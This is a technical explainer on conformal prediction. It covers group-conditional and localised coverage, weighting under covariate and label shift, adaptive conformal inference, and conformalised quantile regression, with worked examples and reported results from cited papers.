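Scores exactly on g add a small error, but never in the direction of too little coverage. With continuous scores and d coefficients, coverage in a group G lies between

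1 − α and 1 − α + d / ((n + 1) · P(G)),

where P(G) is the group's share of the population. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 20 overlapping groups, and g needs only 11 coefficients, one for each attribute and a constant. If each attribute splits the population in half, 1,000 calibration cases guarantee every group a coverage between 90% and 92.2%. A randomised version of the method has exactly 90%. However, the guarantee does not extend to combinations of attributes, such as women over 60 who smoke, unless the user adds a function for them.

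The analyst therefore has to choose the class before calibration. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes this as a drawback because it requires precise knowledge of the expected populations, and adds that the prediction sets may be too large to be useful. The method also solves a new optimisation problem for every new case. If the class has more coefficients than there are scores, g can pass through every score, whatever the candidate, so the prediction set includes every outcome. For very flexible classes, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty to the fit. Coverage is then no longer exact, but they can estimate the shortfall or excess for any particular reweighting, and in a simulation their estimates matched the observed coverage.

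A simpler alternative fits g to the calibration scores alone and then leaves it fixed. Earlier work by Jung and colleagues had used this for overlapping groups. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, it covered noticeably too few outcomes with 10 to 20 calibration cases per coefficient, as one would expect from the bias of quantile regression described earlier. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, proved that with high probability the shortfall in a group is at most a constant times

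√( α(1 − α)/P(G) · d log n / n ),

and that no method can improve on this rate. His result holds for the calibration set actually drawn, while the guarantee of Gibbs and colleagues averages over calibration sets. The price is a looser bound. With 11 coefficients, groups of half the population and α = 0.1, the expression is about 12 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 1.5 for 100,000, before multiplying by the constant. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of result to groups that depend on the outcome as well as the inputs, again with an error that grows as the group gets smaller.

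When the inputs are images, there may be no obvious list of groups. Kaur and colleagues found that prediction sets miss most often where a classifier is confident and wrong, so they calibrate on the classifier's confidence and a trust score for each image. The trust score is the distance to the nearest training image outside the predicted class, divided by the distance to the nearest one inside it. A low score suggests that the prediction may be wrong. On photographs of skin conditions, this improved coverage across skin types, although the method had no information about skin type.

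### Calibration on nearby cases

Localised methods give more weight to calibration cases whose inputs are close to the new case's, instead of dividing cases into groups. If similar cases had large errors, the threshold goes up. A bandwidth h sets how quickly the weights fall with distance.

Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, explain that the most direct version of local weighting can lose even marginal coverage. The rank argument relies on treating all n + 1 cases alike, but weights centred on the new case depend on which case is new. Leying Guan, who developed this approach, showed that marginal coverage can then be arbitrarily high or low, and restored it by adjusting the quantile level for each candidate outcome. An earlier proposal in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) has a guarantee for cases scattered around one fixed centre, but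 each new centre requires recalculating all the intervals.

Hore and Barber instead draw a random centre near the new case and weight all the cases, including the new one, by their distance from that centre. Given the centre, the new case behaves like a draw from a population in which inputs near the centre are more common, in exactly the proportions set by the weights. A weighted version of the rank argument then gives marginal coverage of at least 1 − α and approximate coverage in neighbourhoods that are not too small. The drawback is that running the method twice on the same case can give different intervals, because the centre is random.

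How close this comes to conditional coverage depends on the bandwidth. Conrad, Isaev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Validity*, bounded the error in conditional coverage for the interval actually produced. Apart from constants and logarithms, the main terms are

h^β + √(1/(n·h^d)),

where d is the number of inputs and β, at most 1, describes how smoothly the distribution of scores changes with x. A small h makes the first term small, because the neighbours resemble the new case, but it leaves few of them. If 1,000 calibration cases are spread evenly over inputs between 0 and 1, about 100 lie within 0.05 of a typical case in a single input. With two inputs, about 10 lie within 0.05 in both, and with three inputs only one.

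With the best bandwidth, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−β/(2β + d)). For β = 1, halving the error takes 8 times as much data with one input variable and about 4,000 times as much with ten. The bound also assumes that every part of the input space has a minimum density of cases, and that the distribution of scores does not jump between nearby values of x. The second assumption rules out the altered distributions in the impossibility proof, or at least makes the alterations large enough to notice.

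*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) separates the conditional error of many such methods into three parts: error in estimating the score, error from a finite calibration set, and mismatch between the new case and the calibration cases. Conrad and colleagues show that the mismatch disappears if the score has the same 1 − α quantile at every x. Scores based on the true conditional quantiles meet this condition, so adaptive intervals based on estimated quantiles can come close to meeting it.

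### What a parametric model assumes

The linear-regression interval has the conditional coverage that the theorem seems to rule out. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that when the model's assumptions hold, the t-distribution used to build the interval is the same at every x. The interval therefore covers exactly 1 − α of outcomes at each x, even in a small sample.

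This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns methods that work for every distribution, because this interval only has to work for one family. In each distribution in that family, the same line and variance apply to all inputs, so cases with very different inputs are informative about the new one, even if the sample contains no similar cases. The family excludes the altered distribution in the proof, which has an enormous spread in one small region.

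The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption. In the two-group example, a normal model with a separate variance for each group gives ±1.64 and ±4.93, the correct intervals for both. A normal model with constant variance estimates a standard deviation of about 1.61 in a large sample and gives every case ±2.65. It covers 99% of quiet cases and 62% of noisy ones, and the overall coverage of 92% again obscures the shortfall in the noisy group. The single conformal threshold undercovers the noisy group just as badly, but its guarantee is only for marginal coverage, and it meets that guarantee.

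Measuring coverage within the right group of held-out cases can reveal the failure. Among 100 noisy test cases, the constant-variance interval would contain about 62 outcomes instead of 90, far too few to be explained by chance. But no test set can check coverage at every x, because a region too small to appear in the training data will usually be missing from the test data too.

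## What happens when new data differ from the calibration data?

The rank proof for conformal prediction uses exchangeability only to give each of the n + 1 scores the same chance, 1/(n + 1), of being the new one. Without exchangeability, the set still contains the outcome exactly when the new score is among the k lowest. But if new cases tend to have larger errors than the calibration cases, the chance of this is below k/(n + 1), and the intervals miss too often. If new cases tend to have smaller errors, the intervals are wider than necessary.

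A change in the mix of cases can lower coverage even if each type of case behaves as before. In the earlier two-group example, the conformal interval of ±2.37 covers 98.2% of quiet cases and 57.0% of noisy ones. If the noisy group grows from a fifth to half of all new cases, overall coverage falls from 90% to 77.6%.

Time series are rarely exchangeable, because noisy and quiet periods tend to last. Thresholds calibrated on calm stock market days are too low in a crisis.

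Decisions based on a model's predictions can also make new cases differ from the calibration data. Suppose each prediction equals the true value plus an independent error, and the true values and errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The 90% interval is then the prediction ±1.645. If an engineer builds only the designs with the top 1% of predictions, the intervals contain the true value for fewer than 40% of them, because a very high prediction usually includes a large positive error.

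### Weighting by the ratio of input densities

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, by Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas, introduced weighted conformal prediction. The method corrects for a change in the distribution of the inputs. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the outcome for given inputs stays the same.

1. Train the model and compute the calibration scores as usual.
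2. Give each calibration case the weight w(Xᵢ), where w(x) is the density of inputs x among new cases divided by their density among calibration cases.
3. Give the new case the weight w(x) and an infinite score, since its true score is unknown.
4. Divide all n + 1 weights by their total.
5. Take as the threshold the smallest score at which the weights of that score and all lower ones add up to at least 1 − α, and keep every outcome that scores no higher.

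With equal weights, this method is ordinary split conformal prediction. The proof assumes that the n + 1 cases are known, but not which of them is new. Under covariate shift, the chance that a given case is the new one is proportional to its w, so the weights replace the equal chances of 1/(n + 1). Coverage in the new population is then at least 1 − α.

In the two-group example, quiet cases fall from 80% to 50% of the population, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Noisy cases rise from 20% to 50%, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With a large calibration set, these weights raise the threshold from 2.37 to 3.85 and return coverage to 90%. That 90% averages nearly 100% coverage in the quiet group and 80% in the noisy group.

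The ratio is usually unknown, but it can be estimated from unlabelled inputs from the new population. Analysts train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If it gives input x a probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p). Multiplying every weight by the same constant makes no difference. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* includes a test on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA aerofoils, with a linear regression as the base model and a shifted test set made by resampling. Across 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised the latter to 90.8% with the true ratio and 91.0% with estimated ratios. Even with only five input variables, one of the classifiers, a random forest, sometimes gave an input a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and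 his co-authors limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative. A common estimate of its effective size is

(Σ w(Xᵢ))² / Σ w(Xᵢ)².

In the two-group example, 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of about 640. A new case with a very large weight may get an infinite interval. For example, if the weights of 100 calibration cases add up to 100 and the new case has a weight of 21, the new case holds 21/121, or 17%, of the total. The calibration cases hold only the other 83%, so a 90% interval has to be infinite.

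Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same remedy for label shift, where the frequencies of the outcomes change but the distribution of inputs for each outcome does not. For example, a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. Under label shift, the weights are ratios of outcome frequencies.

### Limits under a known shift

Even when the ratio is known exactly, a shift limits how precise the calibration can be. Isaev, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration*, studied intervals that move the endpoints of a quantile regression by a conformally chosen amount. Let M be the average squared weight among calibration cases, when the weights average 1. With m calibration cases, the main calibration error in conditional coverage is of order

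√(M/m).

They also constructed a problem in which no rule for choosing the threshold can improve on this rate. All the new cases have the same input value, and only a fraction 1/M of the calibration cases share it. The other calibration cases give no information about the new ones, so with M = 4, only 1,000 of 4,000 calibration cases are useful. If the new cases are spread over K input values that each need their own threshold, the rate becomes √(MK/m). With M = 4 and K = 25, only about 40 of the 4,000 cases are useful for each value. These lower bounds apply to constructed problems, and milder ones may be easier.

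The other part of the error comes from the fitted quantiles, and more calibration data cannot remove it. Isaev and colleagues simulated data with a wave-shaped relationship. As the training set grew, the error of a neural network's intervals kept falling, while the error of intervals built from straight-line quantiles levelled off.

A few large weights need not do much harm. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. Because the weights must average 1, the region is tiny, and M is only about 1.2. Bounds based on the largest weight still treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller.

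### Bounding the loss from an unknown shift

Often nobody can estimate the ratio, or the relationship between inputs and outcome is changing too. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, handle this with weights between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance, such as higher weights for recent cases. The new case gets a weight of 1, and the threshold is again a weighted quantile. For any data whatsoever, coverage is at least

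1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d(R, Rⁱ).

Here w̃ᵢ is the weight of case i divided by the total weight, R is the list of all n + 1 scores, and Rⁱ is the list after swapping case i with the new case. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The rank proof requires all scores, including the new one, to be equally likely to be among the largest. A swap changes that probability by at most d, and the bound adds up these changes. For exchangeable data, every distance is zero. For independent cases, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

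If the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 in total variation per time step, the bound on the loss of coverage is 10 percentage points with 1,000 equally weighted cases, and 2 points with weights that shrink by 1% for each step into the past. If the distribution instead changed abruptly k steps ago, the shrinking weights limit the loss to 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 points for k = 100 and 5 points for k = 300. However, these weights also reduce the effective sample to about 200 equally weighted cases, however long the record is.

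The distances are almost never known, so the bound is more useful for choosing weights than for reporting a coverage figure. It also explains why ordinary conformal prediction, where all the weights are 1, often works on data that are only slightly non-exchangeable. If the data are in fact exchangeable, fixed weights preserve the 1 − α guarantee, whereas density-ratio weights do not guarantee that coverage if the estimated ratio is wrong.

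Barber and colleagues tested these weights with full conformal prediction and least squares. Two of their data sets were simulations, one with two abrupt changes and one with gradual drift. The third recorded electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999, where the noise was greatest in the middle of the period. With a 90% target, coverage was as follows, with the average width in brackets:

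| Method | Abrupt changes | Gradual drift | Electricity | Electricity, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 83.5% (5.99) | 83.8% (3.73) | 85.2% (0.565) | 89.9% (0.639) |
| Weighted calibration | 88.4% (6.83) | 88.8% (4.29) | 89.0% (0.606) | 90.8% (0.652) |
| Weighted calibration and model | 90.6% (4.13) | 90.7% (3.45) | 89.3% (0.527) | 90.8% (0.663) |

Shuffling the electricity data makes them exchangeable, so the ordinary method reaches its target coverage. In the last row, the regression itself also gives more weight to recent cases. This made the predictions more accurate on the three drifting series, so the intervals were narrower than the ordinary method's and still covered more outcomes.

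### Updating α after each outcome

When outcomes arrive one at a time, the method can correct itself. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaces the fixed α with a working value αₜ that changes after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size. With a target of α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss changes αₜ by 0.01 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.009, which widens the next interval. A hit adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, and αₜ stays level only if one interval in ten misses. Three misses in a row lower αₜ from 0.1 to 0.073, and it takes 27 hits to bring it back.

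The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. Once αₜ falls below 0, the interval is the whole number line and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. Above 1 the set is empty and must miss. The working value therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since its total change over T steps is γ times the sum of (α − errₜ), that sum must stay small as well. Starting from α₁ = 0.1, this gives

|share of misses − 0.1| ≤ (0.9 + 0.01)/(0.01 × T) = 91/T.

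After 1,000 steps, the share of misses is within 9.1 percentage points of the target, and after 10,000 steps it is within 0.91 points. A larger γ tightens the bound and speeds up the response to a shift, but makes the interval widths fluctuate more.

Gibbs and Candès applied the adaptive method to the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with γ = 0.005. They plotted four stocks on which a fixed α had clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. For these four, the adaptive method's coverage over 500-day windows varied no more than expected by chance. Its coverage swung much further from 90% when they used the plain error as the score instead of dividing it by the predicted volatility.

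The guarantee covers only the average over the whole sequence. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual one for this reason. Coverage can be poor for weeks after a shift, or always poor for one kind of case. The guarantee also does not limit the width of the intervals. The earlier trick of returning the whole number line 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise also gives 90% coverage in the long run. The update needs each outcome before the next prediction, so it does not directly suit forecasts whose results arrive a year later.

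Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, use a stricter measure. At each step they take the probability of coverage given everything that came before, and record its distance from the target. For independent data with N abrupt changes in T steps, they proved that no method using scores trained on separate data can guarantee an average distance below the order of

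√((N + 1)/T).

Ignoring constants, that is 2 percentage points for 3 changes in 10,000 steps and 10 points for 99 changes. For gradual drift, the limit is of order 1/√T + (V/T)^(1/3), where V is the total change in the distribution of scores. If the drift is steady, V/T does not shrink, so a longer record eventually stops helping. Once the second term dominates, the drift would have to be eight times slower to halve the error.

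Liang and colleagues also give a method that matches these limits up to logarithmic factors without knowing when or how often the distribution changes. It works in rounds, each three times as long as the last, and sets each round's threshold from the previous round's scores. If a recent stretch has far too many or too few misses, the method returns to short rounds so that thresholds based on new scores soon replace the old one.

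### Parametric and quantile models under the same shift

If a model's intervals have the right coverage at every x, they keep that coverage under covariate shift. In the two-group example, a normal model with the correct variance for each group covers 90% of outcomes in any mixture of the groups without weights, and so does an interval between the true conditional quantiles. A normal model with one constant variance gives intervals of ±2.65, and its coverage falls from 92% to 81% when the noisy group grows to half of the cases. If the noise in both groups also becomes 50% larger, the relationship between x and the outcome has changed, and even the intervals that were correct before cover only 73% of outcomes.

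A correct model helps conformal prediction as well. Barber and colleagues consider a linear relationship with normal noise of constant variance, where the inputs form a time series. The data are far from exchangeable, but the residuals of a least-squares fit are nearly exchangeable if the number of cases is much larger than the square of the number of inputs. Full conformal prediction then loses very little coverage.

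Extrapolation depends even more on the model. A car travelling at speed v with deceleration a has a braking distance of roughly v²/(2a). If a is 7 metres per second squared, that is about 20 metres at 60 km/h and 55 metres at 100 km/h. Someone who knows the formula can estimate a from tests at up to 60 km/h and predict the distance at 100 km/h well. A quantile forest trained on the same tests can't predict much more than 20 metres, because its endpoints are always training outcomes. Conformal calibration on those tests allows only for errors as large as those at low speeds, and weighting can't help because no calibration case resembles the new one. But the formula also predicts too short a distance on a wet road, where a is lower.

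Quantile regression intervals have covered too few outcomes under some real-world distribution shifts. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) tested intervals with a 95% target. They covered about 95% of outcomes in two of the comparisons, but 84%, 76% and 57% in three others.

Barber and colleagues compared least squares and quantile regression under the same shift, with conformal calibration for both. The task was to predict how much the Democratic vote in each US county changed between 2016 and 2020. They trained on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and tested on the other 1,957, as a forecaster might on election night. The weights favoured counties that had resembled the new one in 2016. With a 90% target, coverage was:

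| Base model | Ordinary | Weighted calibration | Weighted calibration and model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares | 74.3% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| Quantile regression | 78.2% | 83.6% | 83.5% |

Without weights, quantile regression lost less coverage than least squares, but weighting nearly eliminated the difference. No combination of regression method and weighting reached 90% coverage, presumably because western counties differed from eastern ones in ways that the 2016 demographic data did not capture. The comparison did not include the ordinary parametric interval, so it does not show how much coverage that interval would have lost.

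## What is gained by combining conformal prediction with quantile regression?

Conformal prediction and quantile regression have complementary weaknesses. Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, but with the absolute error as its score, it gives every case an interval of the same width. In full conformal prediction, the widths also vary only slightly when the fitted model is reasonably stable. Quantile regression gives noisier cases wider intervals, but it has no coverage guarantee in a finite sample and often covers too few outcomes. Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) takes the shape of the intervals from quantile regression and uses conformal calibration to correct their coverage.

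### Dividing errors by an estimated spread

Papadopoulos, Gammerman and Vovk proposed an earlier way to vary the width in 2008. Their method keeps the model of the mean and adds a second model, which learns from the training cases how large the first model's absolute error tends to be at each x. Write σ̂(x) for this estimate. The score is

|y − ŷ(x)| / σ̂(x),

and the interval is ŷ(x) ± q̂·σ̂(x). With a threshold of 2, a case with an estimated error of 3 gets an interval of ±6, and a case with an estimated error of 10 gets ±20. Both models depend only on the training data, so the rank argument still gives coverage of at least 1 − α.

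Romano and colleagues describe two weaknesses of using a second model to estimate the spread of the noise. If the noise is constant, estimating its spread only adds random variation, and the intervals tend to be wider than constant-width ones. The more serious weakness is overfitting. The second model learns from the first model's errors on the training cases, which are smaller than its errors on new cases. Calibration can correct this if the training errors are too small by the same factor everywhere, but a large network can fit its training outcomes almost exactly, and the tiny errors that remain are a poor guide to which new cases will be hard to predict.

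Dividing by values near zero also makes the scores unstable, so users often add a constant γ to σ̂(x). The constant can cancel most of the adaptation. Suppose the typical error on new cases is 5 in a quiet group and 15 in a noisy one, but overfitting has reduced the training errors to 0.05 and 0.15. With γ = 1, the divisors are 1.05 and 1.15, so noisy cases get intervals only about 10% wider, although their errors are three times as large.

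### The CQR procedure

CQR estimates the endpoints directly, so it does not need the training errors:

1. Split the data into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. On the training set, fit a lower quantile l(x) and an upper quantile u(x), such as the 5% and 95% quantiles for a 90% target.
3. Give each calibration case the score max(l(x) − y, y − u(x)).
4. Take the k-th smallest score as the threshold q̂, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as before.
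5. For a new case, return the interval from l(x) − q̂ to u(x) + q̂.

The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer endpoint of the fitted band, with a minus sign if the outcome lies inside the band. For a band from 10 to 20, an outcome of 23 scores 3 and an outcome of 12 scores −2.

With a threshold of 1.5, the band from 10 to 20 becomes an interval from 8.5 to 21.5, and with a threshold of −0.8 it shrinks to an interval from 10.8 to 19.2. The threshold is positive when the fitted bands contain too few calibration outcomes, which for 1,000 cases and a 90% target means fewer than 901. A score that was zero for every outcome inside the band could never shrink a band that was too wide. Shrinking can leave a very narrow band with an empty prediction set. With a threshold of −0.8, for example, a band from 10 to 11 would have to run from 10.8 to 10.2.

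An outcome lies in the final interval exactly when its score is at most q̂, so the proof by ranks applies unchanged. Marginal coverage is at least 1 − α if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, however poor the estimated quantiles are.

CQR works with any quantile regression method, which has made it easy to adopt in other fields. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (Bahmani, 2026) uses it to predict stress in soft tissue, because a Bayesian network would need repeated sampling at every step of a large mechanical simulation. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Memmesheimer, Heuveline and Hesser, 2025) identifies CQR as one of two conformal methods that are especially important for estimating treatment effects.

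### How CQR performed

Romano and colleagues tested CQR on 11 public data sets, including medical spending, bicycle rentals and the strength of concrete. They made 20 random splits of each, with 80% of cases for training and 20% for testing. The conformal methods set aside half of the training cases for calibration, while quantile regression alone used them all for training. Outcomes were divided by their mean absolute value, so a width of 1.40 is 1.4 times the typical size of an outcome. With a 90% target, the averages were:

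| Method | Width, forests | Coverage, forests | Width, networks | Coverage, networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformal, absolute error | 2.24 | 89.99% | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Conformal, spread-scaled | 1.82 | 89.95% | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| Quantile regression alone | 2.23 | 92.62% | 1.49 | 88.51% |
| CQR | 1.41 | 90.33% | 1.40 | 90.05% |

With neural networks, CQR's intervals were 35% narrower than the constant-width intervals and 23% narrower than the spread-scaled ones. CQR had the narrowest intervals of the three conformal methods on 10 of the 11 data sets.

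CQR also gave much narrower intervals in a simulation with one input, where the noise varied with the input and about 1% of outcomes were extreme outliers. With random forests, the intervals had an average width of 2.91 for the constant-width method, 2.86 for spread-scaling and 1.99 for CQR. The outliers probably explain much of this difference, because a few huge errors can greatly raise an estimated average error but hardly move the 5% and 95% quantiles.

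CQR gave narrower intervals than quantile regression alone, even though the latter had twice as many training cases. Romano and colleagues suggest that this is because calibration can shrink bands that are too wide and because they tuned the quantile levels only for CQR. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of calibration.

Feldman and colleagues made a more direct comparison on nine data sets. Without calibration, the intervals from their ordinary quantile networks covered between 82.4% and 89.9% of outcomes. Calibration brought coverage to between 89.8% and 90.4% and increased the average interval width by at most 14%.

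As with absolute errors, one can also calibrate the two sides separately, using the scores l(x) − y for the lower endpoint and y − u(x) for the upper one. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 2.5, the band from 10 to 20 becomes 9.5 to 22.5. In the experiment, separate calibration increased the average width for networks from 1.40 to 1.58, with about the same coverage. The extra 13% may be worthwhile when a miss on one side does much more harm, such as underestimating a flood level.

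### Tuning the fitted quantiles

Because calibration corrects the coverage, the fitted band does not have to cover 90% of outcomes before calibration. Romano and colleagues chose the quantile levels by cross-validation on the training data and got levels below the nominal ones. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, used a simpler rule, tuning the band to cover about 1 − 2α of outcomes, or 80% for a 90% target, and relying on calibration to widen it. This generally gave narrower intervals than fitting the 5% and 95% quantiles, probably in part because quantiles closer to the middle are easier to estimate.

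However, tuning can also reduce the average width by covering noisy cases less often. In the earlier example with a quiet and a noisy half (standard deviations of 5 and 15), the true 5% and 95% quantiles give intervals of ±8.2 and ±24.7, an average of ±16.4. Fitting the true 10% and 90% quantiles gives bands of ±6.4 and ±19.2. Calibration adds about 3.0 at each end, so the intervals become ±9.4 and ±22.2. The average half-width falls to 15.8, but coverage is now 94% in the quiet half and 86% in the noisy half. A comparison of average width at equal marginal coverage would favour the tuned intervals without showing the lower coverage in the noisy half.

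Sesia and Candès also varied the share of data used for training. The bands adapted poorly to the inputs when this share was too small, while too large a share left a small calibration set, and coverage varied more from one split to the next. Training on 70% to 90% of the data was a reasonable compromise on all their data sets.

### One shift for every case

CQR's main limitation is that it moves every endpoint outwards or inwards by the same amount. If the fitted band is too narrow for some cases and right for others, calibration widens it for both.

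Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. The model has learned the correct 90% band, ±1.64, for a majority group that makes up 80% of cases. It had few training examples from the minority group, and its band there is only ±0.8. Before calibration, coverage is 90% in the majority and 58% in the minority. CQR adds about 0.28 at each end of both bands, which brings overall coverage to 90%, but coverage is then 94.5% in the majority and only 72% in the minority.

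An alternative, which Sesia and Candès call CQR-r, makes the shift proportional to the width of the fitted band. They compared it with CQR and with CQR-m, an earlier method by Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb that shifts each endpoint in proportion to that endpoint's distance from the median. CQR had the narrowest intervals on all 12 of their real data sets, though those of the other methods were at most 15% wider. CQR-m occasionally produced enormous intervals because an endpoint can lie very close to the median.

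Rossellini, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression*, argue that the correction should be largest where the estimated quantiles are least reliable. CQR-r instead scales it by the width of the band, which measures noise that the band already allows for. In the two-group example, CQR-r would give the majority the larger correction because its band is wider, and minority coverage would be only 67%. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) likewise classes both CQR and CQR-r as methods that account only for noise.

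Rossellini and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which use many estimates of each quantile, for example from models trained on resampled data. The first makes the shift at x proportional to the standard deviation of the estimates there. If that standard deviation were ten times as large for the minority as for the majority, coverage in the example would be about 91% in the majority and 85% in the minority. The second sorts the estimates at each x and uses calibration to choose which percentile of them becomes the endpoint. Moving to a more extreme percentile changes the endpoint most where the estimates disagree most.

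Both remedies keep the marginal guarantee, and for random forests and neural networks they need no more computation than CQR. Rossellini and colleagues report better conditional coverage in simulations and on real data. Still, some errors don't show up as disagreement between estimates. For example, if the true quantile is curved, straight lines fitted to different samples may agree closely and all be wrong.

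Distributional conformal prediction, by Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, adjusts the quantile level instead of the endpoints. If the intervals between the fitted 5% and 95% quantiles cover too few outcomes, it might use the 3% and 97% quantiles for every case. This usually widens the intervals most where the noise is greatest, so it has much the same weakness as CQR-r.

Orthogonal quantile regression is meant to improve the band before calibration by adding a training penalty for any dependence between an interval's width and whether it contains the outcome. Feldman and colleagues combined it with CQR on nine data sets. Coverage was about 90% with or without the penalty, but the penalty made the intervals wider on every data set. The width increased by 6% on protein data and nearly tripled, from 0.55 to 1.51, on data from a simulated naval propulsion plant.

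The correlation between interval width and coverage fell on all nine data sets, by 14% to 77%. Feldman and colleagues also measured the gap between overall coverage and coverage in the worst-covered slice of cases. This gap shrank on six data sets and grew on three, including the naval data, even though the intervals there were much wider.

### How quickly the width approaches its ideal

The usual benchmark for CQR is the interval between the true conditional quantiles. Sesia and Candès proved that, for independent cases and under mild conditions, CQR's intervals converge to this benchmark if the estimated quantiles converge to the true ones. The same holds for CQR-r and CQR-m. Constant-width intervals generally do not converge to this benchmark when the noise varies with the inputs. Conrad and colleagues note that the error in a CQR score never exceeds the larger of the errors in the two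 estimated endpoints.

The theorem does not give a rate of convergence. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression*, derived one for linear quantile models trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model using small random samples of the data. With n training cases and m calibration cases, the expected difference between CQR's width and the benchmark width is at most of order

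1/√n + 1/(α²n) + 1/√m + exp(−α²m).

Two of the terms contain α and grow quickly as α shrinks. With n and m both 10,000 and constants ignored, the first three terms for a 90% interval are each 0.01 and the last is practically zero. For a 99% interval, the second term rises to 1 and the last to 0.37. Bringing the second term back to 0.01 would take a million training cases. As n and m grow, the bound approaches zero only if α shrinks more slowly than both 1/√n and 1/√m. Marginal coverage is guaranteed for any α, but an interval with a very high coverage target may be far from its ideal width.

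This is an upper bound, so the actual error in width may be smaller. The bound assumes that the true quantiles are linear in the inputs, and that outcomes lie in a bounded range where their density never falls below some positive value. But in simulations with 200 to 20,000 training cases and α between 0.01 and 0.2, Yao and colleagues estimated that the error grew roughly as α^(−2.24), close to the α^(−2) in the bound. For larger α, the error fell roughly as 1/√n.

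### Shorter sets for skewed outcomes

Even the interval between the true 5% and 95% quantiles is not always the shortest set with 90% coverage. If the outcomes form two separate clusters, for example, two intervals that leave out the gap may be shorter in total. For skewed outcomes, the shortest interval usually leaves out more of the long tail than of the short one.

Suppose a model estimates the 0%, 10%, 20%, …, 100% quantiles for one case as

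0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 17 and 30.

Each of the ten segments between neighbouring values should contain 10% of outcomes, so outcomes are most concentrated in the shortest segments. The 80% interval with equal tails runs from 1 to 17, a width of 16. The eight shortest segments should also contain 80% of outcomes, but they run from 0 to 12, a width of 12.

Conformal histogram regression (Sesia and Romano, 2021) estimates a histogram for each case and searches it for the shortest interval with enough probability. *Conformal Thresholded Intervals for Efficient Regression* (Luo and Zhou, 2025) avoids the histogram by using 100 segments between estimated quantiles. The score is the length of the segment that contains the outcome, and the prediction set keeps every segment no longer than the threshold. With a threshold of 3, the set in the example is 0 to 12. In other cases, the set may have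 several separate pieces.

Because the threshold is the same for all cases, this method reduces interval width by covering a smaller share of outcomes in cases where they are widely spread. If another case has segments twice as long, a threshold of 3 keeps only the first five segments, which should contain 50% of its outcomes.

Luo and Zhou's simulation shows how large this effect can be. The input x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome lies between 0 and x, with a density that rises linearly. With exact quantiles and a 90% target, the average size is 0.376 for CQR, 0.342 for the histogram method and 0.317 for thresholded intervals. The first two cover 90% of outcomes at every x, but the same formulas imply that coverage for the thresholded intervals falls from nearly 100% when x is close to 0 to 70% when x is 1.

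Thresholded intervals based on neural networks were smaller than CQR's on 11 of 12 real data sets. The exception was a set of 2,161 school test results. But the CQR intervals in this comparison were unusually wide. On six of the data sets, they covered about 93% to 94.5% of outcomes instead of 90%. On the bicycle data, CQR's average width was 1.60, compared with 0.72 for the thresholded intervals. Sesia and Candès had reported 0.50 for a tuned version of CQR on that data, apparently with outcomes on the same scale.

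*Fast Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Interquantile Intervals* (Guo, Luo and Zhou, 2026) introduces conditional interquantile regression (CIR), which always returns one connected interval. CIR starts with the shortest segment and repeatedly adds the shorter of the two neighbouring segments. The score is the number of segments needed to reach the outcome, so every new case gets the same number of segments. With a threshold of 8, the interval in the example runs from 0 to 12, and the interval for the case with segments twice as long runs from 0 to 24. Both should contain 80% of outcomes. A refinement, CIR+, uses the length of the last segment to break ties between scores, which otherwise push coverage slightly above the target.

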